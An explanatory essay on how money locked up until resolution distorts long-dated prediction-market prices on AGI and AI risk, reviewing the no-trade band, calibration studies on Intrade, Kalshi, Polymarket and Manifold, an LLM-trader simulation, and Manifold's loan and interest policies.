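# How locked-up capital distorts long-dated prediction markets on AGI and AI risk

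## Why money locked up for years pulls prices toward 50%

A prediction market is an exchange where people bet on future events by trading contracts. Most contracts are binary. A YES contract pays 1 if the event happens, a NO contract pays 1 if it does not, and the losing contract pays nothing. Manifold uses play money called mana, Polymarket takes real money in the form of cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, a US exchange, uses dollars. Most bets on these sites concern elections, sport and other things that settle soon. But people also bet on when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, or on whether AI will wipe out humanity, and those bets can take years to pay out.

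Readers usually take the YES price as a probability. Suppose YES trades at 0.50 and a trader thinks the event has a 60% chance. She pays 0.50 for something worth 0.60 on average, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% buys NO and pushes it down. The price settles where the two sides balance. If traders are not too averse to risk, that point lies close to their average belief, according to earlier results that Page and Clemen (2013) review in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*

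That argument doesn't account for time. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) considers the same trader, with her 0.50 contract and 60% belief, when the market resolves in five years instead of tomorrow. Her expected gain is still ten cents, but a bond paying 4% a year would earn almost eleven cents on the same fifty cents, at far less risk, so she should buy the bond.

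She faces that choice because of full collateral, the rule that each side pays its whole possible loss up front. At a price of 0.60, the YES buyer puts in 0.60 and the NO buyer puts in 0.40. The exchange holds the full 1 until the market resolves, then pays it to the winner. The winner doesn't have to rely on the loser to pay, but neither side can use the money until then.

### The no-trade band

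Let q be the probability a trader gives the event, and let D be the discount factor, the value today of 1 paid at resolution. If her money could earn 5% a year elsewhere and the market has five years to run, D is 1/1.05⁵, or about 0.78. A YES contract is then worth qD to her, so she gains by buying it only if the price is below qD. A NO contract is worth (1 − q)D and costs 1 minus the YES price, so she gains by buying it only if the YES price is above 1 − (1 − q)D. At any price between those two, she does better not to trade.

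That range, called the no-trade band, has width 1 − D whatever she believes. Its midpoint is ½ + D(q − ½), which is her belief pulled toward 50%. This simplified derivation ignores fees and risk aversion, assumes that she holds to resolution, and leaves out the loans and interest that some sites offer, which in effect bring D closer to 1.

A trader who thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening within five years, and who needs a return of 5% a year, won't trade while YES is priced between about 4% and 26%. If YES trades at 20%, four times her estimate, she still has no reason to buy NO, because it costs 0.80 and pays 0.95 on average, a return of 3.5% a year. She will buy YES when its price is a little over one point below her estimate, but she won't buy NO until the price of YES is almost 21 points above it.

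If every profit-minded trader agreed on 5%, the price could stay anywhere in the band, including at 6% or 24%. People trading for other reasons, such as enthusiasm or hedging, would determine where in that range it settled. Nearly all of the band lies above 5%, toward 50%, so the price can stay wrong by much more in that direction.

The table gives the band for a trader who believes 5%, at various horizons and for two rates of return on her other options.

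| Time to resolution | Band if her money earns 5% a year elsewhere | Band if it earns 50% a year elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.9% to 25.6% | 0.7% to 87.5% |
| 4 years | 4.1% to 21.8% | 1.0% to 81.2% |
| 2 years | 4.5% to 13.8% | 2.2% to 57.8% |
| 1 year | 4.8% to 9.5% | 3.3% to 36.7% |
| 1 month | 5.0% to 5.4% | 4.8% to 8.2% |

The 50% column matters for play money. Mana can't buy Treasury bonds, but tying it up until 2030 keeps a Manifold user from putting it into bets that resolve next week, which are worth a lot to a good trader. Page and Clemen note that a trader who expects to make just 2% per trade earns a bit more than 10% in five trades, and gives that up by freezing the money in one long contract. If a skilled Manifold trader earns 50% a year on other bets, D falls to about 0.2 over four years, and her band for a 5% event runs from about 1% to 81%. The 50% return is an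 assumption, and few people could sustain it for long on a large balance. Still, better traders have wider bands, so the people best able to correct a long-dated price have the least reason to do it.

At a price of 2%, a NO buyer also needs about 50 times as much capital as a YES buyer. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a post by a developer of a play-money site that competes with Manifold, makes this point about Manifold's market on UFOs and adds that the NO holder is usually a skilled trader with a big balance, while the YES holder is an eccentric believer. If so, the traders who must tie up the most money also have the best other uses for it.

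Locking up capital pushes long-dated prices away from what traders believe and toward 50%, and this displacement can be largest when resolution is furthest off. The band closes in on 5% as you read down the table. So if beliefs don't change, a displaced price should move away from 50% as resolution nears. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) derives the same pattern for contracts that are almost sure to pay, whose prices rise as settlement approaches even when beliefs stay the same. A long shot's price may therefore fall from 15% to 8% over three years because of news, or only because resolution is closer.

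### From one trader to a market price

The band describes one person's choice. Two papers, starting from different assumptions, work out what happens to the price when many such people trade with each other.

Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, starts from the money each side puts at risk. At a YES price of 20%, the YES buyer puts up $0.20 and the NO buyer $0.80. Suppose both could earn 8% elsewhere over the life of the market. The YES buyer then needs an expected profit of 1.6 cents to make the bet worthwhile, and the NO buyer needs 6.4 cents. Someone who puts the probability at 22% will buy YES, while someone who puts it at 15% will stay out, even though the second person disagrees with the price by more. Because the cheaper side needs a smaller expected profit, more of its supporters take part, which lifts the price above the average belief until the two sides balance.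 At a YES price of 80%, NO is the cheaper side, so the price is pushed below the average belief.

Antweiler's traders are averse to risk, which the simple derivation above left out, but this doesn't change the edges of the band. If we take the version of the model's equations that Maresca gives and solve for the prices at which a trader wants exactly zero contracts, we again get qD and 1 − (1 − q)D. Risk aversion limits how much a trader buys once the price is outside the band.

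Page and Clemen start with the traders who abstain. They assume that traders are indifferent to risk and that each has a fixed budget to spend entirely on YES, entirely on NO, or not at all. At a given price p, everyone whose belief lies between 1 − (1 − p)b and pb abstains, where b is 1/D. If the price is 80% and b is 1.2, everyone with a belief from 76% to 96% abstains. That range extends 16 points above the price but only 4 points below it, so would-be buyers of the favourite drop out over a much wider range of beliefs than would-be sellers do. Demand falls by more than supply, and the price drops toward 50%.

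The wider gap is only part of the explanation. A budget spent on YES at 0.80 buys only a quarter as many contracts as the same budget spent on NO at 0.20, and in Page and Clemen's algebra, when b is close to 1, this exactly cancels the effect of the wider gap. The shift then depends on how many traders hold beliefs just above the price and how many just below. Their proof therefore requires that, for a price above 50%, beliefs become more common as one moves up past the price. This holds in a wide range of cases. Even with no waiting, a market of fixed-budget traders settles somewhat nearer 50% than the median belief, so the bulk of opinion tends to lie on the side of the price farther from 50%. The proof also covers only mild discounting. For b of 1.1 and 1.2, Page and Clemen simulated markets of 10,000 traders, some with risk aversion and some without, and found the same shift each time,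 strongest for prices near 0 and 1.

A trader with the same belief and the same D doesn't trade at the same prices under both explanations. Maresca presents them as different, and they do differ in how much people buy and in how the market clears.

In Page and Clemen's model, nobody trading for profit should pay more than 1/b for either side. With interest at 5% and a year to run, trading should therefore stop above about 0.95 and below about 0.05, but people in real markets do trade at those prices. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders may have unusually low discount rates, enjoy gambling, or want to influence the price others see.

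### "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?"

For an event with no chance of happening, the band still has width 1 − D and lies entirely above zero. A 2025 Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year was close to a pure test of this. For months, NO traded at around $0.96. Gebele and Matthes calculate that $1,000 of NO bought at that price would earn roughly 4.2% after being held on the platform for most of a year.

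That price, read as a probability, gives the Second Coming a 4% chance. Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, asked why nobody was correcting it. Three days after the market opened, YES was at 3%. Betting it down to 1% would have meant locking up more than $1 million until the end of the year to win about $13,000, which is less than Treasury bonds paid. The no-trade band leads to a similar conclusion. If money can earn 4% elsewhere over a year, someone certain that the event will not happen has no reason to buy NO until YES passes about 3.8%.

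A discount on NO makes YES more expensive because the two prices must sum to 1, give or take trading costs. One YES and one NO together always pay exactly $1, and Polymarket credits anyone who holds both with that dollar straight away, so a matched pair is never locked up. If NO traded at 0.96, roughly what a dollar paid in a year is worth now, and YES at nearly nothing, anyone could buy both and make about four cents immediately. Any discount on the near-certain side is therefore added to the price of the long shot. Gebele and Matthes write a contract's price as its probability times a discount, D. That works for the near-certain side, but it cannot hold for both sides at once, because the two prices would then sum to D instead of 1.

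One commenter under Neyman's post blamed the rule that the YES and NO prices must add up to a dollar today, even though the dollar is paid out a year later. If the two prices could float separately under the same interest rate, the commenter argued, their ratio would reveal the true odds. The distortion grows with the time to resolution. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere and the market has five years to run, an event that everyone knows to be impossible could trade at almost 22% without giving anyone a reason to bet against it.

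This explains why nobody sold the price down, but not who was buying YES. About $3.3 million went into the market over the year, most of it on NO, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), and every NO bet needed someone on the other side. Part of the answer seems to be that, at prices this extreme, Polymarket pays liquidity rewards only to traders who post orders on both sides. Side bets can also matter. InGame (2026) reports that the following year's version of the market hovered around 2.5 cents until Polymarket users could also bet on whether its price would pass 5%. People then bought YES, raising the price to 4.7 cents. So the long-shot price in such a market doesn't cleanly measure the interest rate either.

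### Selling before resolution

One objection is that traders can sell before the market resolves. A trader who thinks YES is overpriced at 20% can buy NO at 0.80 and sell it once other traders come to agree with her. If the price of YES falls to 10% within a year, she sells at 0.90 and makes 12.5%, a fine return however far off the resolution date is. Her annual return then depends on how soon the price moves, which could be soon if, for instance, decisive news is due.

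But somebody has to buy the position from her, and that person takes over the wait. Suppose the buyer also puts the probability at 5% and can also earn 5% a year elsewhere. With four years left, NO is worth at most 0.78 to that buyer, who discounts the remaining years just as she did. That is less than she paid, so she would sell at a loss. Selling early helps if the next buyer thinks the event is less likely than she does, or would earn less on the money elsewhere.

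Selling early can also push the price the wrong way. In the comments under the same post, Neyman describes a trader who has paid 97 cents for NO in the Jesus market. In November she sees a better bet, a candidate for mayor of New York priced at 70 cents whom she thinks 85% likely to win. To free up money for it, she is willing to sell her NO at 95 cents and take a two-cent loss. The YES price has then risen from 3% to 5%, even though nobody thinks the Second Coming has become more likely. Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader and friend of Neyman's, suggested that the YES buyers were hoping for such a rise and betting that the other side would run short of cash.

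In late October 2024, Kamala Harris traded at around 0.3% to win safe Republican states such as Kentucky. On election day, Neyman reports, those prices jumped to about 1.5% because people who had bet against her there needed the money for other election bets. Anyone who had bought at 0.3% could then sell for five times as much, even though Harris had perhaps a 0.1% chance of winning the state. In June, five months before the election, the Democrats had traded at 6.5% in Kentucky. Neyman puts their real chance at about 1%, so traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year by betting against them, in order to keep their cash free.

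## What trading records and simulated markets show

If locked-up money pulls prices toward 50%, then among contracts trading long before resolution, fewer than 20% of those priced at 20% should pay out, and more than 80% of those priced at 80% should. Calibration, the match between prices and outcomes, should therefore get worse as the horizon gets longer. Researchers have checked this against real trades and tried to reproduce it in simulated markets. They agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

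### Calibration at longer horizons

Page and Clemen used 1,787 markets and about 513,000 transactions from Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted from 27 to 649 days. Many had linked outcomes, since only one candidate can win an election, so Page and Clemen grouped the markets into 597 competitions. They then drew ten trades at random from each competition, which kept a few huge markets, such as those on the 2004 presidential race, from dominating the sample.

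Across all time horizons, contracts priced at 0.20 paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 0.80 paid out 87.4%. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%, while prices in other markets were only slightly off. When Page and Clemen split the trades at 100 days before expiration, the earlier prices were further from the actual payout rates in both political and non-political markets.

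They showed that split only in a graph, without numbers. Maresca gives the bias beyond 100 days as 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points at prices of 0.20 and 0.80. That range may be a misreading, because the gap at 0.20 with all horizons pooled is exactly 4.7 points, and 10.9 is the percentage of political contracts priced at 0.20 that paid out. A bias of several points fairly describes the Intrade data, but it is less clear how much of that bias comes from the horizon.

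Page and Clemen also fitted a formula in which the distortion grows with each day left to run. It can't be applied to the horizons of most AGI markets. The parameter that ties price to probability starts at 0.88 and falls by about 0.001 for each day left to run, so it reaches zero at roughly 880 days, where every event would have the same price. Maresca extended the formula to two years and got implausible biases of more than 30 points.

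*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger and newer set of 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. It measured calibration as a slope, which equals 1 when prices match outcomes and rises above 1 when prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope went from 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed to 1.32 more than a month before closing. Leaving aside any general lean toward YES or NO, a slope of 1.32 means that contracts priced at 20% pay out about 14% of the time.

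Sports markets fit the lock-up explanation well, with a slope of 1.04 between two days and a week before closing and 1.74 beyond a month. Political markets don't, because their slope was already 1.83 between two days and a week before closing, and it was 1.73 beyond a month. Traders give up little by tying up money for three days, so something else must be holding political prices near 50%. Le also puts everything beyond a month into one group, so we can't use the data to compare two-month markets with two-year ones.

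Distant events are also harder to predict, which makes all of these results harder to interpret. Ignorance alone shouldn't hurt calibration. Traders who know little about an event should price it closer to how often such events usually happen, and contracts priced at 20% should still pay out 20% of the time. But people who know little may also judge badly. Page and Clemen describe experiments in which people start from equal odds for every outcome and then adjust too little. Traders who did this would overprice long shots most when they knew least, usually far from resolution, and lock-up would produce the same pattern. Page and Clemen note that lock-up can explain their results without this bias, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

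In markets that opened after mid-January 2005, buying every contract above 0.50 and selling every contract below it returned 9.55% on average. The profit disappeared only at an assumed discount rate of 25%. The bias persisted even though Intrade paid a bank rate of interest on balances over $20,000. Either many Intrade traders had much better uses for their money than a savings account, which is possible for people who trade often, or lock-up was only part of the cause.

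### What near-certain contracts reveal

Gebele and Matthes try to avoid the information problem by studying contracts whose outcome is in little doubt. They kept Polymarket markets listed by the end of 2025 that ran for at least two weeks and had one side at 0.90 or higher for seven days in a row. They dropped markets whose price later reversed sharply.

A buyer who pays $0.98 for a contract that is sure to pay $1 in six months earns about 4.1% a year. But a price of $0.98 could also mean that traders see a 2% chance of losing. Gebele and Matthes therefore calculate annual returns from only the highest prices at each horizon, where there should be the least doubt. The strictest version, which takes the lowest return at each horizon, gives an average of 3.1% a year. Two looser cut-offs give 4.4% and 6.9%.

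Gebele and Matthes then used these returns to correct the prices. Their test covered 154,298 daily prices of 0.90 or more, from 4,273 markets. Before the correction, these contracts were underpriced by about 1.7 points more for each extra 100 days to settlement, or about six points more over a year. Correcting for a return of 3.1% a year reduced this effect by 48%, and correcting for 4.4% reduced it by 60%. Correcting for 6.9% reduced it by 88%, and what remained could easily be chance. The reductions were slightly larger when they estimated the return from one set of events and applied it to others.

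Most of the range from 48% to 88% therefore comes from the choice of return, and 88% is probably too high. Even the highest prices can reflect some doubt about the outcome, and a looser cut-off includes prices with more of it. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt inflates the return they infer. The two lower returns are close to what short-term Treasury bonds have paid recently, and they would put the share due to waiting at around 50% to 60%.

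Even that may be generous. Dropping the markets that reversed sharply removes some of the cases in which doubt turned out to be justified. This makes the remaining contracts look more underpriced than they did to traders at the time, and the effect is probably larger at long horizons, where there is more time for a reversal. Also, if the inferred return measures what traders could earn elsewhere, it should rise and fall with other interest rates. But its correlation with lending rates on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, was only about 0.37, and its correlation with Treasury yields was weak.

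The correction helps much less when Gebele and Matthes apply it to a larger set of about 507,000 daily prices, many of them below 0.90. The table gives the typical gap between price and outcome frequency, calculated as the square root of the mean squared gap they report.

| Time to settlement | Typical gap before correction | Typical gap after correction | Fall in squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 5.6 points | 5.5 points | 1% |
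| 30 to 60 days | 6.4 points | 6.2 points | 5% |
| 60 to 120 days | 5.7 points | 5.4 points | 12% |
| 120 to 180 days | 7.7 points | 7.2 points | 12% |
| Over 180 days | 7.0 points | 6.3 points | 20% |

The gain grows with the horizon, as expected if waiting is costly. But most of the gap remains beyond 180 days, and it was already 5.6 points in the last month before resolution, when waiting costs almost nothing. The correction may be part of the reason, because it divides every price by the discount factor D, which raises long-shot prices that lock-up has already pushed too high.

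### Interest and early release of money

If the cost of waiting causes the discount on near-certain contracts, the discount should be smaller on exchanges that make waiting cheaper. Kalshi pays interest on money tied up in positions, and its highest near-certain prices stay closer to $1 than Polymarket's and change less with the horizon. Gebele and Matthes graph this comparison but don't treat it as a clean test, because the exchanges also differ in users, fees, liquidity and settlement rules.

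Polymarket also reduces the discount in some events with several possible outcomes by letting traders exchange NO contracts for cash before settlement. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will win, and a trader holds NO on A and NO on B. At least one of those contracts must pay, because A and B can't both win. Polymarket lets her exchange the pair for $1 now and a YES contract on C, so she waits only for any payout on C. In general, someone with NO on m outcomes can get m − 1 dollars back immediately, minus any fee, so the discount on the remaining payout is spread over m contracts. If a dollar at settlement is worth 96 cents today, a near-certain NO would sell for about 96 cents on its own. In an event with eight outcomes, seven of them nearly sure to lose, it would sell for about 99.4 cents. Gebele and Matthes find roughly this pattern, with near-certain prices closer to $1 in events with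 six to eight outcomes than in those with three to five. This is stronger evidence than the Kalshi comparison because all the contracts trade on the same exchange. Traders can't make this exchange on a question with a single yes-or-no answer.

### Four days against two years

In a simulation, the researcher can change the horizon and keep the information the same. Maresca ran 400 markets, each with ten traders played by GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. The true probability of the event was either 5% or 95%. Each trader had $10,000 and saw 200 random draws with that chance of success, so a trader who saw 12 successes would estimate the probability at around 6%.

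The traders bought and sold for ten rounds and then invested their leftover cash. In half the markets, the event resolved after four days, too soon for other investments to earn much. In the other half, it resolved after two years, over which a safe asset returned 8% and a risky one returned 20% on average. Half of the markets at each horizon paid position interest, at the safe rate, on the market value of the traders' contracts. Each result below is an average over 100 markets.

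| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Four days, interest | Two years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the last price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 75% | 17% | 74% | 62% |
| Gap between best buy and sell offers | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Trading volume | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |

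Without interest, the longer horizon added 0.72 points of error. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model to these conditions had predicted that an event with a 5% chance would trade at about 11.5%, an error of roughly six points. With interest, the longer horizon added 0.12 points, 83% less than without interest.

The 83% figure is an imprecise ratio of two small numbers. Based on the reported p-value, interest could have removed about 0.1 to 1.1 points of error. The result also depends on the choice of price. With the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers instead of the last trade price, the longer horizon added 0.40 points of error, and neither that increase nor the effect of interest was statistically significant.

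Lock-up had a much clearer effect on participation than on price, which barely moved. The longer horizon cut the share of wealth held in contracts from 75% to 17%, and paying interest raised it back to 62%.

The no-trade band helps explain how both can happen. For a trader who believes 5% and can safely earn 8% over two years, the band runs from about 4.6% to 12%, and the model's 11.5% is near the top. But the simulated traders all had decent information about the same event and no emotional stake in it, so there were no enthusiasts bidding up YES and little to keep the price high.

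Thin participation is a problem even when the price is right. It makes trading more expensive, and interest did little to reduce that cost in the simulation. Maresca also argues that thin markets are easier to manipulate.

### Why the estimates differ

Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the pricing problem, because traders in real markets usually also have less information about events further away. That could explain some of the Intrade bias. The comparison also mixes different prices, since the Intrade figures are for contracts at 0.20 and 0.80, while the simulated events had chances of 5% and 95%. Page and Clemen found that Intrade prices very close to 0 and 1 seemed well calibrated.

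The Polymarket results are harder to reconcile with the simulation, since they concern contracts that were nearly certain. If returns of 3.1% to 4.4% a year held over two years, they would lower the price of a sure contract by about 6 to 8 points, which is close to what the theory predicts and about ten times what Maresca found. The difference may lie in who was trading, as real markets attract gamblers and true believers, while Maresca's traders were told to maximise their wealth. Maresca also left out traders with a low tolerance for risk, after they rarely took part in pilot runs.

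The Polymarket evidence seems the better guide to the size of the distortion in real markets, despite the problems with doubt and sample selection. The simulation is better evidence that a longer horizon by itself keeps money out. None of these studies tests a five-year horizon. The longest Intrade market ran for 649 days, the simulated markets ran for two years, and Gebele and Matthes put everything over 180 days into a single group.

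### Manifold's own record

All of the trading records above come from real-money exchanges, and results for Manifold's play-money markets could differ. Brier.fyi, a site that compares the accuracy of forecasting platforms, rates Manifold as less accurate than other platforms on questions they share, but still calibrated, according to *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025). These ratings cover Manifold as a whole, and prices that are calibrated on average could still be off at long horizons.

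The LessWrong forum post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) examines prices at three times in Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets. Prices were too high by about 8 points three days after opening, 6 points halfway through and 1 point three days before resolution.

The early prices were too high across the whole range, including above 50%, where lock-up should make them too low, so this pattern only partly matches the effect of lock-up wearing off. More than 6,000 of the markets were about New Year's resolutions for 2024, and only 16% of those markets resolved YES. The author thinks they account for a good part of the bias.

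The post also scores how much better the prices predict outcomes than the rate at which markets of that kind resolve YES. A score of 0 means no better, and 1 means perfect prediction. For markets that took about a year to resolve, the score three days after opening was close to 0. The 4,215 markets tagged as AI, which were of all lengths, scored 0.17 three days after opening, 0.31 halfway through and 0.64 near the end. Early scores would be low if traders simply didn't know much yet, so the low scores aren't evidence of a pull toward 50%.

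Even these numbers are provisional. A commenter pointed out that the author had filtered markets by how long they lasted and how many traders they ended up with, which nobody could have known when the early prices were set. The author agreed and said the post would return to draft. Using only resolved markets also overrepresents YES outcomes among long-dated markets, because a market on whether something will happen by 2030 can usually resolve early only if it happens.

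Manifold doesn't seem to have offered better evidence. In January 2026 it overhauled its loans and briefly paid interest on positions, partly to make prices more accurate. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), the user No_uh asked SG, who announced the changes, for any data showing that long-term markets were "concerningly inaccurate". SG replied that "things can always be better!" and gave no figures.

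## Manifold's loans and the case for paying interest instead

Manifold has been trying to free up locked mana almost since it opened. In early 2022 a trader pushed its market on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad down from 58% to 40%. The bet looked like a bargain, but the trader expected it to lock up the money for a long time. Austin Chen, a Manifold co-founder, agreed this was a problem and listed possible remedies. Manifold could give small interest-free loans on the first ten mana of a bet, lend against the value of long-term positions, or charge a fee on idle cash. It could also open short-term markets on the price of a long-term one, such as where the Olympiad market would stand on April 1. Chen preferred the small loans.

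### Four years of changes

Manifold had already experimented with loans for placing bets by May 2022 (Congdon, 2022, *Manifold Markets*). That August, it introduced a second version, which lent users back part of their stake every week (Manifold, 2022). The payments later became daily. According to an older Manifold FAQ, each day users received 2% of the part of their stake they hadn't yet borrowed, and they repaid the loans when they sold or the market resolved. Someone who bet 1,000 mana got 20 the next day and 19.6 the day after. The FAQ says the loans were meant to make it worthwhile to bet on markets that wouldn't resolve for months or years.

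Manifold ended platform loans after April 30, 2024, according to a company notice quoted in *Manifold exploring real cash prizes*. That spring, the company had unimpressive growth and revenue and decided to add cash prizes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024). A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, objected that nothing now offset the cost of waiting. A frequent Manifold user agreed that this was a big problem, but thought the loans had mostly hidden it by letting people borrow too much. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a post on the same forum, said it was plausible that loans improved long-run calibration, but that nobody had demonstrated it.

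The cash prizes didn't last either. In March 2025 Manifold told its investors that it had returned to play money and planned to become "the leading platform for AI forecasting and discussion". It also brought back daily loans, which at least one user was taking every day by about mid-2025. By early January 2026 Manifold had cut the daily amount from 1.5% to 1%. A commenter under *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) remembered it once being 4%.

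On January 10, 2026, Manifold announced that it would replace its free daily loans with margin loans, which cost 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year with compounding. It also began paying position interest of 5% a year, but only on shares that turned out to be right. A bet of 100 mana on YES at 50% that won after a year would pay 210 mana instead of 200. Many users objected, and Manifold brought the daily loans back. It then dropped the interest, explaining that the daily loans made it less necessary and that users had created fake markets to collect it. Manifold also thought that spending the same amount of new mana in other ways could excite people more.

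### A fair bet, with and without loans

The case for interest comes from *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, a post by the Manifold user brod in the newsletter Zero Expectation. Suppose a trader bets 100 mana at even odds on a fair coin, and the market pays out in a week. On average she gets her 100 mana back. But if she values mana 1% less for each day she waits, 100 mana in a week is worth 93.2 to her now, so the bet leaves her 6.8 mana worse off.

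With daily loans, Manifold lends her 1% of the unborrowed part of her stake each day. She gets 1 mana on the first day, 0.99 on the second and so on, then repays it all on day seven. Having that money a few days early is worth about 0.2 mana to her, which leaves a loss of 6.6. If Manifold instead paid her interest of 1% a day on the position, she would receive 1 mana a day and keep it, and her loss would fall to 0.07.

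According to the post, loans only change when payments happen. Faster lending helps, but unless Manifold returns the whole stake immediately, some of a trader's money is tied up for a while, and if she discounts future money even slightly, a fair bet becomes a losing one. Interest adds mana, so a high enough rate can make up for the wait.

This is correct, but the example is unfavorable to loans because a loan that builds up at 1% a day has almost no time to grow in a week. A commenter under *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* also pointed out that the 1% in the loan system is the speed at which a user can borrow, so it should not be compared with an interest rate. Interest of 1% a day is 365% a year before compounding. At the 5% a year that Manifold paid, the trader would lose 6.7 mana, slightly more than with the loans.

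Loans do much better over four years, a common wait in AGI markets. The table repeats the calculation for a trader who discounts at 0.1% a day (about 44% a year), a rate that might suit someone who does well on other Manifold bets. The calculation assumes uncapped loans, daily payment of any interest, and a position that stays worth 100 mana.

| | Loss over one week, discounting at 1% a day | Loss over four years, discounting at 0.1% a day |
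|---|---|---|
| No loans or interest | 6.8 mana | 77 mana |
| Free loans at 1% a day | 6.6 mana | 9 mana |
| Interest at 5% a year | 6.7 mana | 66 mana |
| Interest at the trader's own discount rate | 0.07 mana | 0.08 mana |

The loans return half her stake within 69 days and 90% of it within about 230, and she can use that mana until the market resolves. She then owes almost exactly 100 mana and expects to receive 100, so her expected payout goes to repaying the loans. As *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) observes, the effect is the same as locking up her capital for a fixed time, however long the market runs. At 1% a day, that time is about 100 days.

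A 9-mana loss is still worse than it sounds, because any winnings that might offset it also arrive four years late. For a trader who puts the probability at 5% and discounts at 0.1% a day, the no-trade band, which accounts for this delay, runs from 1.2% to 78% without loans and from 3.6% to 32% with them. Interest at 5% a year, paid in extra shares, would lower the top of the band only from 78% to about 74%.

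If she compares the bet with a bond paying 5% a year, uncapped loans shrink her band from 4.1%–21.8% to 4.9%–6.5%. Paying 5% compound interest would close it. If her alternative is other bets on Manifold, loans narrow the band far more than 5% interest does, but still leave it wide.

### What the caps take back

Manifold limits how much users can borrow. In April 2026, its FAQ set free loans at 1% to 3% of the value of a user's positions per day, depending on whether the user subscribes. Users can borrow up to 5% of their equity (the value of their positions minus outstanding loans) against any one market and up to 10% in a day. Their total loans can reach 100% of equity, or 200% or 300% with the two higher subscriptions. Subscribers can also take margin loans at 0.03% a day. Only public, ranked markets that are at least a day old and have more than ten traders qualify for loans.

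The daily loan now seems to be a share of the whole position, including the part already borrowed. In January a user called travis checked a position worth 2,090 mana and saw the loan on it rise by 21 mana in a day. At that rate, the whole stake would be lent back in 100 days, which would cut the four-year loss from 9 mana to about 5 if no cap applied.

But the per-market cap does hinder large bets, and it hurts one side more than the other. Suppose two users each have equity of 100,000 mana, so that each can borrow 5,000 against one market. YES is at 20%, and each buys 25,000 shares, on opposite sides, and holds them for four years. The YES buyer pays 5,000 mana and can eventually borrow all of it back, while the NO buyer pays 20,000 and can borrow back only a quarter. With the loan formula and discount rate from the table, waiting costs the YES buyer about 9 mana per 100 staked and the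 NO buyer about 58. So if enthusiasts have overpriced an unlikely event, the loans mostly help the enthusiasts.

The limit on total loans discourages long bets in another way. Irigi, a user commenting on Manifold's January announcement, explained that when only the per-market limit existed, you didn't have to think about how long a market would run if your bet was small enough to stay under the limit. Now each loan uses up room that could support another bet, and you earn more by using that room for markets that resolve soon. Irigi thought a total limit could work if Manifold also paid interest, but that without interest it would push people into short-term markets.

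Most users may never reach the total limit, since at 5% per market they would need loans on at least 20 markets. The active traders who do reach it probably affect prices more. One of them, AnonUser, owed about 126,000 mana against a net worth of 121,000 and complained of having no mana left to invest in a three-year market with returns above 5%. Margin loans wouldn't have helped much unless AnonUser could sell early, because interest at 0.03% a day comes to about 33% over three years.

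### Objections to interest

Position interest pays the same rate on a four-year bet as on a string of weekly ones. AnonUser pointed this out when Manifold's SG defended the 5% rate as a way to support long markets. Someone who always keeps her mana in bets earns no extra interest by choosing a longer one. The table above therefore overstates how much interest helps long markets attract such a trader.

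*Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* similarly argues that interest can replace what a bond would have earned, but not the profits a good bettor gives up on other bets. Maresca's simulated traders responded strongly to interest, but they were choosing between a single market and outside investments.

The critic recognises that better traders have higher opportunity costs and suggests a different rate for each size of account, perhaps 30% a year below 10,000 mana and 3% above a million. This makes some sense, because people with huge balances often can't find enough good bets. But the size of an account is a crude guide to what its owner could earn elsewhere, and the tiers still wouldn't favour long bets over short ones.

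The old loans favoured long bets because they built up slowly. A user called AhronMaline explained that borrowed mana trickled in over months and had to be returned when the market resolved, so traders built up large loans by holding long positions. With margin loans on demand, a trader can put the same borrowed mana into a market that closes within days. SG replied that Manifold had paired the margin loans with interest for this reason, but interest at the same rate on short and long bets can't restore the advantage long bets had. The return of the free loans restores some of that advantage, at least for users who are below their total limit.

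Ziddletwix, a trader with a balance of about 2 million mana, doubted that expected value was the main obstacle. Ziddletwix argued that most people don't notice small differences in it, and that they avoid long markets because of the lack of feedback and doubts about whether Manifold will still exist in 2029. That sounds right for the typical user. But prices depend heavily on traders who watch their returns closely, and some of them do react. When Manifold took away the free loans, AnonUser raised the minimum edge they would bet on from 1.8% to 4%. This is only one trader's account, but it is what one would expect from the no-trade band.

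Paying interest is also expensive. An exchange that holds dollars can invest them and pass on some of the return. While Manifold was offering cash prizes, a market creator suggested in *Will Manifold pay interest (on Mana, Shares, and Prize Points)?* that it put its cash in Treasuries to fund interest, though traders gave interest on shares only a 13% chance. Mana isn't backed by bonds, so Manifold has to create new mana to pay interest, and most of it goes to people who already have a lot. Ziddletwix expected to collect 100,000 mana a year just by keeping a spare balance somewhere safe.

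Three days before the announcement, a user called Sketchy had described a way to do that, which was to open a long-term market called "resolves YES", put almost everything into it and use it as a piggy bank. Paying interest on positions but not on cash is similar to the fee on idle balances that Chen had listed in 2022, since both make mana left in an account lose value relative to mana in a bet. Users could get around either one by keeping idle mana in a fake market, where it would count as a bet.

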